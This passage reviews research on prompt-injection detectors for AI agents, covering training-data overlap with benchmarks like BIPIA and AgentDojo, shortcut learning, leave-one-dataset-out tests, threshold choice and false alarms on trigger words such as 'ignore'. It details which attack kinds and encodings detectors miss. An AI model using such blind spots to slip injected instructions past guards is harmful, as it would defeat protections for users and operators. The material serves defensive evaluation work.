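Both agent benchmarks are simulations, and their tidy records are easier to process than the long documents and messy web pages that real tools return. Liu also chose which attacks to use in τ-bench and where to place them, and he notes that a different placement, such as in product reviews, might have favoured other detectors. The relative results that held on both benchmarks are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage. All the attacks were fixed in advance, and attackers who adapt to a detector lower its recall further.

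### What the detectors had already seen

PIGuard's training data is public, so Liu could check whether PIGuard did well on BIPIA because it had trained on the same text. He searched the data for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of every clean BIPIA document, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization.

PIGuard's training set contained 1,116 labelled BIPIA inputs, which were whole emails, tables and programming answers with and without attacks. They included 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of the clean emails, but none of the attacks in the test half. PIGuard's developers had therefore kept to BIPIA's own split between training and testing. Liu's 95.1% comes from test attacks only, and the figure was 97.9% with attacks from both halves.

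The small difference shows that such a split gives little protection. The test attacks were new strings, but they came from the same source as the training attacks and appeared in the same kinds of document. PIGuard's score is a good measure of how well it handles more material from BIPIA, but AgentDojo's outputs are different.

PIGuard's training set also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only inside short prompts, never inside tool outputs. Liu had placed all 62 in τ-bench's product names, so he could test whether PIGuard was better at catching attacks it had seen in training. At a 1% FPR, it caught 52.1% of the outputs with a seen attack and 55.8% of those with an unseen one. Only nine attacks were unseen, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit, but there is no sign of a large one.

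Horizon-Labs is the opposite case, because its training inputs resembled an agent's tool outputs but the attacks in them differed from those in the benchmarks. Liu searched the five public datasets of planted injections in its training mix and found no attacks from BIPIA or InjecAgent and none of AgentDojo's templates.

From this Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs, and that familiarity with the attack strings matters much less. The PIGuard evidence for this is strong, but the other results in the table fit it less well. According to its model card, Sheltron was trained partly on agent inputs, yet it caught only a fifth of AgentDojo's injections, while Prompt Guard 2 caught more than two-thirds even though its card mentions no agent data. The detectors also differ in age, underlying encoder and input limit. PIGuard processes only the first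 512 tokens of an output while Horizon-Labs processes 2,048, and Liu did not test how much this difference contributes to the gap in their scores. Wolf Defender's AgentDojo score also needs some caution because its developer had already evaluated it on attacks taken from AgentDojo.

A text search can also miss a lot of overlap. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on another guard, reports a 27.1% overlap between a Russian test set of injections and the guard's training data. For an English test set translated from the same original items, the search found only 0.07% because it could not match text across languages. The paper also reports that removing 199 exact copies from a separate test of unsafe prompts changed the guard's F1 only from 0.8229 to 0.8230. As with PIGuard, deleting the copies leaves a test full of similar items, so an unchanged score does not prove that the guard would do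 equally well on unfamiliar data.

Benchmark data could also overlap with the pretraining data of the general language model underlying a detector. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation by the maker of a competing detector, argues that BIPIA and similar public datasets almost certainly appear in the pretraining data of any modern detector. If so, the exposure did not help much, since thirteen of Liu's fifteen detectors caught fewer than 40% of BIPIA's attacks. The clear leader was the one whose developers had trained it on labelled BIPIA examples.

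### How one comparison came to favour PIGuard

Developers were already getting advice based on PIGuard's BIPIA results. Mozilla.ai, which maintains an open-source library for running guards, compared ten detectors in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025). It used BIPIA's emails and tables to test the detectors on attacks outside their usual domain. PIGuard caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables, and was the only detector that did well on both. Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively.

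Liu's audit later showed, though, that PIGuard's training data overlapped with BIPIA. The comparison was not meant to favor PIGuard, and its results would not have revealed the overlap.

Mozilla.ai's team also treated BIPIA as a collection of attacks only, although it includes clean documents, and took 11,248 harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, a chatbot safety dataset. Because every attack was in an email or table and every harmless item was a chatbot prompt, a detector could score well by telling emails and tables from prompts, without recognising any attack.

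PIGuard also raised false alarms on the harmless prompts, which the headline scores don't show. Its precision of 79% on the email test and 88% on the table test implies that it flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts. On BIPIA's own clean documents, Liu measured a false-alarm rate of 0.2% for PIGuard at the default threshold. The detector's false-alarm rate thus depended heavily on where the harmless text came from.

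Mozilla.ai's figures also suggest that a ranking of detectors on one type of content may not hold on another. On emails, Sentinel had a slightly higher F1 than PIGuard, with a recall of 82%. On tables, the other half of the test, its recall was 2%, so choosing a detector by the email results alone would have meant missing almost all the attacks there.

WashU Engineering's *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* presents the comparison as recognition of PIGuard, which researchers at the university developed. It also quotes Zhang on the team's decision to release the training data, code and models. Outsiders could check the BIPIA score only because of that release. Of the fifteen detectors, only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs disclosed enough for Liu to audit, so some of the others may have similar overlaps that no outsider can find.

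Mozilla.ai has since tightened its rules for comparing scores. Its documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset version, labels, metric, threshold rule and test software. Each result can also carry a warning that the detector's developers trained it on the test data. On Mozilla.ai's page for *PIGuard*, the NotInject result has this warning, but the two BIPIA results, which are from the 2025 comparison, do not.

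### Attacks with unusual goals

Every attack in AgentDojo tries to make the agent do something consequential, such as sending money. BIPIA's attacks are more varied, and Liu used its five groups to see which attack goals detectors miss. Three groups apply to text. Task-relevant attacks change how the assistant answers the user's question, for example by making it reply in Base64, an encoding that people cannot easily read. Task-irrelevant attacks try to get the assistant to do an unrelated, harmless task. Targeted attacks serve a specific aim of the attacker's, such as promoting a scam. The other two groups plant code, either to spy on a system (passive attacks) or to alter it (active attacks).

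Task-irrelevant attacks were the hardest to detect. PIGuard caught 93% of them, again helped by its training. Prompt Guard 1 came next with 39%, and every other approach that Liu broke down by goal caught 20% or less. Prompt Guard 1 may have done better than its successor because it defines an attack more broadly.

On BIPIA, Sheltron caught 87% of the task-relevant attacks and 88% of the targeted ones, but only 16% of the active code attacks. So a single average for BIPIA can fail to show that a detector misses most attacks of one kind.

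How much this matters depends on the agent. An injection that makes an assistant solve an arithmetic puzzle wastes time but does little damage, while one that changes the answer to the user's question could do real harm, even though the agent never takes a suspicious action. Testing a detector only on AgentDojo would not show whether it catches this second kind of injection.

### Does it help to know the user's request?

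Most of these detectors receive only the tool output. Liu also tried two general language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, as judges that received the user's request as well. He asked each model whether the output contained text meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for, and based the score on the probabilities that the first word of its answer would be "yes" or "no".

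| Judge | AgentDojo recall at 1% FPR | τ-bench recall at 1% FPR | BIPIA recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

These results on the agent benchmarks are respectable for models not trained as detectors. Llama could not have memorised AgentDojo, because its training data ends in December 2023, about six months before the benchmark's release. Horizon-Labs still did better on all three benchmarks with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

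The Qwen judge caught 69% of the passive code attacks and 61% of the active ones, but only 1% of the task-relevant attacks. Liu points out that he asked the model about unrequested actions and tasks, and told it not to flag ordinary requests between people. An instruction to answer in Base64 is arguably not covered by that question. But an order to do unrelated work clearly is, and neither judge caught more than a fifth of those attacks, so the wording of the question explains at most part of the misses.

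Liu did not run the judges without the user's request, so we can't tell from their scores how much the request contributes. Only Sheltron, whose input format has a field for the user's goal, was compared directly with and without it. Including the goal raised AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered recall at 1% FPR from 20.1% to 9.0%. On τ-bench, recall fell from 95.2% to 65.4%, and the share of harmless outputs flagged at the default threshold rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's developer does not document this use, and the model may never have learned to use the extra text. Both judges are also small models from 2024. In the study by Jia and colleagues, larger models separated hijacked tool calls from legitimate ones almost perfectly, but they were judging the agent's action, which is stronger evidence than the text the agent had read.

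### The effect of layout and labels

Some false alarms come from a text's markup. The passages of software documentation that PIGuard flagged were full of HTML tables, badges and links, and contained few instructions. When Liu removed this markup, PIGuard's false positive rate on the documentation fell from 24.6% to 5.6%, and ProtectAI v2's fell from 9.8% to 4.2%.

The same happened with tool outputs. In YAML, each value follows a key, such as "title", "participants" or "description" in a calendar entry. When Liu removed the keys from the AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's FPR at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its recall stayed about the same, at 74.3% compared with 73.1%. Sheltron's source label, discussed earlier, had the largest effect.

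These changes are easy improvements for anyone who already runs one of these detectors at its default threshold, but they helped much less at a 1% FPR. Without the YAML keys, PIGuard's recall on AgentDojo was still only 3.0%. ProtectAI v2 improved from 0.5% to 13.2%, which still leaves most attacks undetected. On τ-bench, the right source label raised Sheltron's recall from 92.3% to 95.2%. A change of layout can lower the scores of many harmless outputs, but the threshold for a 1% FPR depends on the few that score highest. On AgentDojo, PIGuard apparently still scored those few as high as the attacks.

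### Why Prompt Guard 2 looks good here and bad on the web

Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of the injections in AgentDojo and 57.9% of those in τ-bench. On web pages, however, it caught less than 10% in all but one of the tests by Chen and colleagues and Cao and colleagues.

The threshold explains part of the difference. Liu tuned it separately on each benchmark to give a 1% FPR, while the web studies mention no such tuning and appear to have used the detector's ordinary verdict. At its default threshold, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo and none on τ-bench, so the tuned threshold was probably lower and let the detector catch more attacks. Liu does not publish the detector's recall at the default threshold, so the size of this effect is unknown. Meta also tuned the threshold in its own AgentDojo test, where Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks with the loss of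 utility held at 3%, compared with 22.2% for a ProtectAI detector.

But threshold tuning is not the full explanation. In Chen and colleagues' test set, the published recall and precision imply that Prompt Guard 2 flagged 13 of the 500 attacked pages and 6 of the 500 clean ones. That is an FPR of 1.2%, so a threshold tuned to 1% would have caught no more attacks. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), which used a mixture of datasets dominated by BIPIA, both versions of Prompt Guard also missed more than 90% of attacks at their default thresholds. With the threshold set for a 1% FPR, none of the methods tested caught more than 12.5%. Liu's tuned figure for Prompt Guard 2 on BIPIA, 10.4%, is consistent with this.

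The wording of the attacks probably matters more. AgentDojo's templates fit Prompt Guard 2's narrow definition of an attack, but the everyday requests in Chen and colleagues' pages do not. Mozilla.ai's page for Prompt Guard 2 reports a similar split at the default threshold. The detector caught 97% of the attacks from Gandalf, a game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password, but its F1 was only 0.24 on a general collection of injections. The τ-bench result fits this explanation less well, because Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half of the attacks there even though Liu describes them as unlike direct prompt injections.

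An operator can lower Prompt Guard 2's threshold to catch more of the attacks it was built for. But when the attack is an everyday request planted in a web page, Chen and colleagues' figures suggest that a lower threshold would mostly add false alarms.

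## Why does a guard that looks near perfect in testing fail on new data?

PIGuard, whose training data included some of BIPIA's material, did very well on BIPIA and badly on AgentDojo. Many guards do worse on new data even without that overlap, and a common explanation is shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what makes a text an attack. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of this one problem.

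### Recognising the source instead of the attack

Suppose a developer trains a detector on 1,000 harmless office emails and 1,000 attacks from a game in which players try to extract a password. Every attack includes the game's standard paragraph about guarding the password, and no email does. A detector that looks only for that paragraph labels all 2,000 texts correctly without learning anything about attacks. If the developer sets aside a fifth of the texts for testing, the detector scores 100% on those too, because they come from the same two sources. But it will label a calendar invitation with a planted instruction as harmless, because the invitation lacks that paragraph.

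Public data can make other shortcuts just as easy. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) points out that popular attack collections repeat a few well-known templates, while their harmless samples are often greetings or short factual questions. A detector can tell the attacks from the harmless samples by looking for a few keywords.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

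Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how far ordinary tests overestimate a detector's performance on new sources. The study used activation-based detectors, or probes. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token, and a probe feeds one of these vectors to a small classifier. With Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin used the final layer's vector of 4,096 numbers for the last token of the user's message. Fomin trained only the classifier, which was linear like the last layer of an ordinary detector, and left the language model unchanged. A probe adds little computation when the agent's model is already running, but it requires access to the model's internals, so a business that rents its model would have to run a second, open model alongside it.

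Fomin combined 18 datasets into a collection of about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. They cover indirect injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and attempts to extract passwords, as well as ordinary prompts and emails. Two of the datasets resemble the example above. Enron consists of harmless emails from the company of that name, and Mosscap consists of attacks that all include the same paragraph about a secret password. The main tests merge Mosscap with a small dataset of the same kind, leaving 17 datasets.

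Ordinary cross-validation splits the samples at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Every dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO) instead trains on all datasets but one and tests on the one left out:

LODOᵢ = Metric(*f*₋ᵢ, *D*ᵢ)

*D*ᵢ is the left-out dataset, *f*₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on all the others, and the metric may be accuracy or AUROC. The classifier can no longer infer the label by recognising a source from its training data.

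| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The scores in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points.) An AUROC of 0.996 means a random harmless item outscores a random attack about 4 times in 1,000. At 0.912, this happens about 88 times in 1,000. The drop doesn't show up on the datasets' official test sets, where Llama's AUROC is 0.997, because those test sets come from the same sources as the training sets.

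Six datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each of them with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. Leaving it out lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 points, depending on the dataset. With Llama, the probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks without having trained on that dataset, but only 71.4% of LLMail-Inject's attacks and 42.8% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. With the smallest Qwen model, it caught none of InjecAgent's attacks. An average over datasets is therefore a poor guide to how a probe will do on a new one.

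Part of the fall in AUROC may come from pooling the scores of 17 classifiers, which had different training sets and may not score on the same scale. Pooling can't explain the whole fall, because AUROC within a single left-out dataset was as low as 0.655, on BIPIA.

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, found a similar drop with 29 datasets and five probe designs. AUROC was 0.998 in cross-validation but between 0.81 and 0.92 on datasets left out of training. All three work at Zenity, the security company where Fomin did the first study, so this is not an independent replication.

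### Which features depend on one dataset?

Activations are hard to interpret because each number mixes several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is another network that rewrites the activation vector as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. The one Fomin used for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept, such as role-play or explosives. A linear classifier trained on these features gives each one a weight, and a large positive weight marks the feature as strong evidence of an attack.

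To find features that owe their weight to a single dataset, Fomin defined a retention score:

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ (*w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ)

*w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* after training on all the data, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset *i* is left out. The score is the lowest of these ratios. Here is an invented example with two features and three datasets:

| Feature | Weight with all data | Without emails | Without password game | Without jailbreaks | Retention |
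|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to ignore earlier instructions | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.80 |
| Mentions of a secret password | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 / 2.0 = 0.05 |

The two features look equally important in the full classifier. But the second loses almost all its weight when the password game is left out, so its value as evidence came from that one dataset. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Negative retention means that the feature switched between being evidence of an attack and evidence of harmlessness.

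By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 for Gemma (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, the share is 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often on attacks than on harmless text, so a simple check that compared only those rates would not have flagged them as shortcuts.

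Low retention also doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. If only one dataset contained attacks in Base64, a feature that detects Base64 would lose its weight when that dataset was removed, even if it helped identify a real kind of attack.

The activations contain enough information for a classifier to take the shortcut. Fomin trained a linear classifier to name each sample's source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time using the sparse features and 89.1% using the original activations, compared with about 5.6% for guessing.

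But removing the 14 shortcuts changed AUROC by only 0.1 points. Fomin suggests that other features compensate for the missing ones, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

More direct evidence comes from changing the text. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate one dataset of harmful requests from one dataset of ordinary instructions. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless in the published comparisons, so they were evidently reacting to phrasing.

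Yet when Wang and colleagues asked the language models themselves whether a request was safe, the models were right at least 96% of the time. The models had the information, but training on those examples didn't make the probes use it.

These probes were trained on only one dataset for each class, as in the example of emails and passwords. They were at least 98.8% accurate on new samples from the training sources but caught between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other datasets. Fomin's probes, trained on 16 datasets, usually did much better on the seventeenth, so variety helps but doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues tested harmful requests, not injections, and an injection detector may rely on different cues.

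### Seven remedies that fell short

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier depend less on the source of its data. The first six used Llama and the last used Gemma. The final column gives the change in overall accuracy on left-out datasets.

| Method | What it does | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Penalises the classifier if a second one can name the dataset from its internal features | +0.4 |
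| Subspace projection | Deletes the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets | −1.75 |
| Weighting by size | Gives samples from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Milder weighting by size | Does the same, using the square root of the size | −0.5 |
| Weighting by category | Balances the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances harmless and malicious samples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
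| Removing shortcuts | Sets the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

Fomin compares these changes with Llama's 8.4-point gap. The comparison is rough because the gap is measured in AUROC and the changes in accuracy, but no method improved accuracy by even one point. The tuning was not exhaustive, and adversarial training gave unstable results, so a better version of that method may exist.

Subspace projection is the most informative failure. Deleting the 16 directions that identify a dataset raised accuracy on LLMail-Inject by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset also seem to help identify attacks, so deleting them removes some of what the classifier needs. About 9.2% of the attack classifier's weight lay in those 16 directions, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance.

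David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, later found a partial remedy. They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the language model to classify the input, and took the activations from the end of that instruction. The software then discards the instruction, so it does not affect the agent's answer. With Llama, average AUROC on nine left-out datasets rose from 0.898 to 0.936. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" or "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign".

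With Llama, naming the meaningful labels in the instruction raised average recall at a 1% false positive rate from 31% to 51%, while using "A" and "B" lowered it. Even the improved probe caught only about 31% of the attacks in three of the nine datasets. With Gemma, it caught 4% of Mosscap's attacks. All the tests used chat-style inputs, and David and Fomin call any extension of the results to tool outputs a conjecture.

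### Other guards at the same false-positive rate

A probe that loses accuracy on new data might still be better than the alternatives. Fomin compared the Llama probe with Prompt Guard 2, LlamaGuard (Meta's guard for harmful conversations), and Llama-3.1-8B used as a judge that answers whether an input is safe. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that it flagged the same share of ordinary harmless samples as the other guard. The last four columns show the percentage of attacks caught.

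| FPR | Guard | Indirect injection | Jailbreaks | Harmful requests | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3 | 48.5 | 36.7 | 100.0 |
| 0.4% | Probe | 20.5 | 20.4 | 45.8 | 11.5 |
| 3.0% | LlamaGuard | 27.4 | 28.9 | 97.4 | 15.2 |
| 3.0% | Probe | 60.4 | 55.6 | 63.9 | 54.1 |
| 4.4% | Llama as judge | 7.1 | 60.0 | 85.8 | 31.8 |
| 4.4% | Probe | 64.9 | 62.7 | 67.0 | 63.4 |

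At a matched false positive rate (FPR), the probe caught more indirect attacks than LlamaGuard and the judge. But Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly twice as many as the probe at an FPR of 0.4%, contrary to Fomin's conclusion that the probe leads all three. This comparison matters most for an agent that reads hundreds of harmless tool outputs. The probe's recall on indirect injections fell by two-thirds when the FPR dropped from 3.0% to 0.4%.

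Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on password extraction may be misleading. Every password-extraction input includes the standard paragraph about guarding the password, and no harmless input does, so the detector may have reacted to that paragraph instead of the attacks.

Fomin did not run Prompt Guard 2 or LlamaGuard on InjecAgent, because neither accepts descriptions of tools. An operator can still use such a detector by giving it only the tool's output, as Liu did with Prompt Guard 2 on AgentDojo. The judge accepted InjecAgent's inputs and caught 21.5% of the attacks, while the probe caught 94.5% at the same false positive rate.

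The judge's results also depend on how the question is worded. Across four wordings tested on a smaller set of inputs, recall on indirect injection ranged from 11% at an FPR of 1.4% to 93% at an FPR of 18.9%. The best practical version included three worked examples and caught 46.0% at an FPR of 3.5%, compared with 68.2% for the probe at about the same FPR.

### Do single-class datasets create the gap?

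Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a guard can label their text correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from. The gap between results in testing and on new data may be due to this choice of datasets, and might disappear with a better-built collection.

The gap remains on the mixed datasets. Fomin excluded BIPIA, whose samples in this collection are 95% malicious, and found that accuracy on the other five mixed datasets dropped by an average of 12.5 points, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2. Some single-class datasets make the overall gap look smaller, because collections of ordinary prompts are easy to classify whether or not the probe has trained on them.

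Even in a dataset with both classes, the attacks and harmless samples may come from different sources, so the dataset could still contain shortcuts. The best threshold also ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets, so some of the accuracy lost at a fixed threshold comes from a badly placed threshold rather than an inability to rank attacks above harmless text.

Another possible explanation is that leaving out a dataset removes the only examples of some kind of attack. Fomin tested this by leaving out whole categories. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out to 44.6% with the whole category left out, so the related dataset had helped. On indirect injection, accuracy fell only from 62.3% to 61.6%. On average, training on two injection datasets did almost nothing to help the probe with a third, so missing coverage alone doesn't explain the result on injections.

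### Do fine-tuned guards have the same problem?

Most detectors an operator can download are fully fine-tuned encoders rather than probes, and fine-tuning the whole encoder might let it learn better features. Fomin did not run the leave-one-dataset-out test on a fine-tuned guard because it would mean repeating a compute-intensive training run for every dataset. A small neural network on the same activations had an AUROC of 0.841, lower than the linear classifier's, so a more flexible classifier doesn't necessarily generalise better.

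Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, ran a related test on a fine-tuned detector, using 5,441 synthetic prompts. Harmless and malicious instructions both appear inside and outside the quoted documents. This matters because position can become a shortcut, as *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports for models fine-tuned to resist injection. The detector was 100% accurate on a random split. When Akhi kept three types of attack out of training and tested mainly on those, accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for flagging every prompt. Neither more training data nor a larger encoder consistently improved the results.

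The detector missed most attacks hidden in encodings such as Base64. Adding 24 examples of two attack types missing from its training data raised accuracy on the other missing types from 66.7% to 96.5%. But the training data contained no harmless text in these forms, so the detector learned a new shortcut, which was to treat the form itself as a sign of an attack. On a separate set of prompts with unfamiliar encodings, the share of harmless prompts it passed fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. Patronus Protect avoids this by also encoding some of Wolf Defender's harmless training examples.

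Released detectors also have trouble with new data. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set a threshold for each of three detectors, ProtectAI v2 and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, targeting a 1% false positive rate on one dataset, and used the same thresholds on all the others. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks. The average score for missed attacks was never above about 0.01, so an operator can't tell from a low score that a detector is unreliable on the new data.

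Calibration error, a standard check, may not reveal this either. It measures how far a detector's scores are from the actual share of attacks. For Prompt Guard 2 on one indirect injection test set, it was only 0.06 overall but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The set contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless texts, so the harmless texts mostly determined the overall figure.

Two smaller results also show guards doing worse on new data. The first version of *GuardNet* (2026), a detector made of small neural networks, did well on data like its training set but had an F1 of 0.46 on an unseen dataset. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91% on public prompts to 34% on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard screens for harmful content in general, so that result is only indirect evidence about injection.

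Poor transfer is common, but some trained guards do work on new data. WebAgentGuard and the Horizon-Labs detector both did well on outside benchmarks (Chen and colleagues; Liu). *AlignSentinel* (2026) also reports good results on benchmarks outside the training data, for a guard that classifies patterns in a language model's attention.

Such a result is less convincing when the harmless text used for training and testing came from the same source. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports 99.98% recall and no false alarms when its guard, AdvGuard, was tested on a family of attacks absent from its training. But the harmless prompts for training and testing came from one pool, so a guard could do well by recognising that pool and flagging everything else. In Fomin's results on the Enron emails, the source of the training text made a large difference.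 The probe flagged 0.8% of the emails in the official test set when it had trained on others from the same source, but 17.4% of Enron emails when it had trained on none.

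## Why do guards flag harmless content, and can moving the threshold cure it?

Over-defence is a guard's tendency to flag harmless content that resembles an attack. For example, a programmer may ask whether to "ignore" a warning in some code, but the same word appears in many prompt injections. When Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, gave a question like this to ProtectAI v2, the detector flagged it as an injection, and most of its attention fell on the word "ignore". The detector used a shortcut, reacting to the word instead of the request.

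### A test made of trigger words

Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure the problem. They began with one collection of attacks and one of ordinary requests, ranked the words in each by frequency, and computed the difference in rank for every word *w*:

Δ*r*(*w*) = *R*ₕ(*w*) − *R*ₐ(*w*)

*R*ₕ is the word's rank in the harmless collection and *R*ₐ is its rank among the attacks, where 1 is the most frequent word. A word that ranks 50th among the attacks and 2,000th in harmless text has a difference of 1,950, which makes it a candidate trigger word. GPT-4o-mini removed irrelevant candidates, and three people with security expertise rated the rest on a five-point scale. Li and Liu kept the words with an average rating above 3.

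GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, and the researchers checked them by hand. Every alarm on NotInject is therefore false. A guard that never raised an alarm would get a perfect score, so the results mean little without recall. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Guard | NotInject flagged | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
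|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| Deepset | 94.7 | 65.9 | 91.5 |
| Fmops | 94.4 | 65.4 | 93.5 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4 | 13.8 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 13.3 | 9.2 | 79.1 |
| InjecGuard | 12.7 | 14.3 | 77.4 |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4 | 9.1 | 53.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 28.3 |

The first three guards also flagged about two-thirds or more of the ordinary prompts, so trigger words explain only part of their failure. Another reason is Prompt Guard 1's broad injection class, which Jacob and colleagues found covered even "hello!"; they used the jailbreak class instead. ProtectAI v2 is a clearer case of sensitivity to trigger words. It flagged 24% of sentences with one trigger word, 52% with two and 54% with three. But the topics change too, with more technical questions and fewer everyday ones among the sentences with three trigger words.

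### Training on harmless uses of the same words

To reduce false alarms in InjecGuard, their own detector, Li and Liu used a method they named "Mitigating Over-defense for Free". They first trained the detector on public datasets, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token that the detector flagged revealed a bias. Li and Liu had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences around random combinations of one, two or three of these tokens, added the sentences to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch.

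The remedy was needed partly because Li and Liu had earlier added 435 synthetic attacks in formats that were rare in the public datasets, such as CSV files and emails. Adding them raised recall from 70.2% to 76.0%, but it also raised false alarms on NotInject from 24.8% to 35.7%. The next table starts from that version of the detector.

| Harmless sentences generated | NotInject flagged | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
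|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 14.0% | 71.1% |

The remedy reduces false alarms without lowering recall only up to a point. Between 500 and 2,000 sentences, each reduction in false alarms came with a loss of recall. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on these same tests. Retraining from scratch also mattered, since the existing detector still flagged 31.9% of NotInject when they only continued training it on the new sentences.

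The NotInject result is also less independent than it looks. Li and Liu did not train InjecGuard on NotInject itself, but the same language model wrote both the test sentences and the new training sentences from the same kind of prompt. InjecGuard still flagged 24% of the harmless prompts from WildGuard, an outside dataset. InjecGuard, renamed PIGuard in 2025, is also the detector that flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool outputs on AgentDojo, partly because of their markup.

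### Later results on NotInject

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran NotInject on eight guards, seven of which Li and Liu had not tested, and found few false alarms. IBM's Granite Guardian did worst, flagging 1.8% of the group of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of the group with three. None of the others flagged more than 3.5% of any group, and two flagged nothing. However, these guards screen for harmful content such as violence, not for injections, so they are less likely to react to "ignore". Some react to other words instead. WildGuard flagged at most 2.7% of any NotInject group but 23% of a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

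One of the two guards with no false alarms was the researchers' own LLaDA-Guard, which tries to avoid dependence on single words. It hides parts of a text *x*, measures how well it can reconstruct them under each label, and takes the difference:

*s*(*x*) = log *p*(*x* | unsafe) − log *p*(*x* | safe)

A positive score means the "unsafe" label explains the text better. Every hidden word contributes to the score, so one suspicious word should count for less. The idea is promising, but Lek and colleagues did not test whether LLaDA-Guard catches injections. The guard also still flagged 12% of the prompts that contained alarming words.

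An injection detector does much worse on NotInject when its threshold has to keep false alarms low. Akinrele and Gowda combined NotInject's 339 sentences with 339 attacks from another dataset. ProtectAI v2 caught none of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) and 0.3% at a 5% FPR. Yet on a larger test with ordinary harmless prompts, it beat Akinrele and Gowda's own models at both rates.

The same study demonstrates how trigger words cause harm. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs caught 54% of the attacks at a 5% FPR. Adding features that marked explicit attack language, such as references to the system prompt, helped a little on data like the training set but cut recall on the NotInject test from 54% to 5%.

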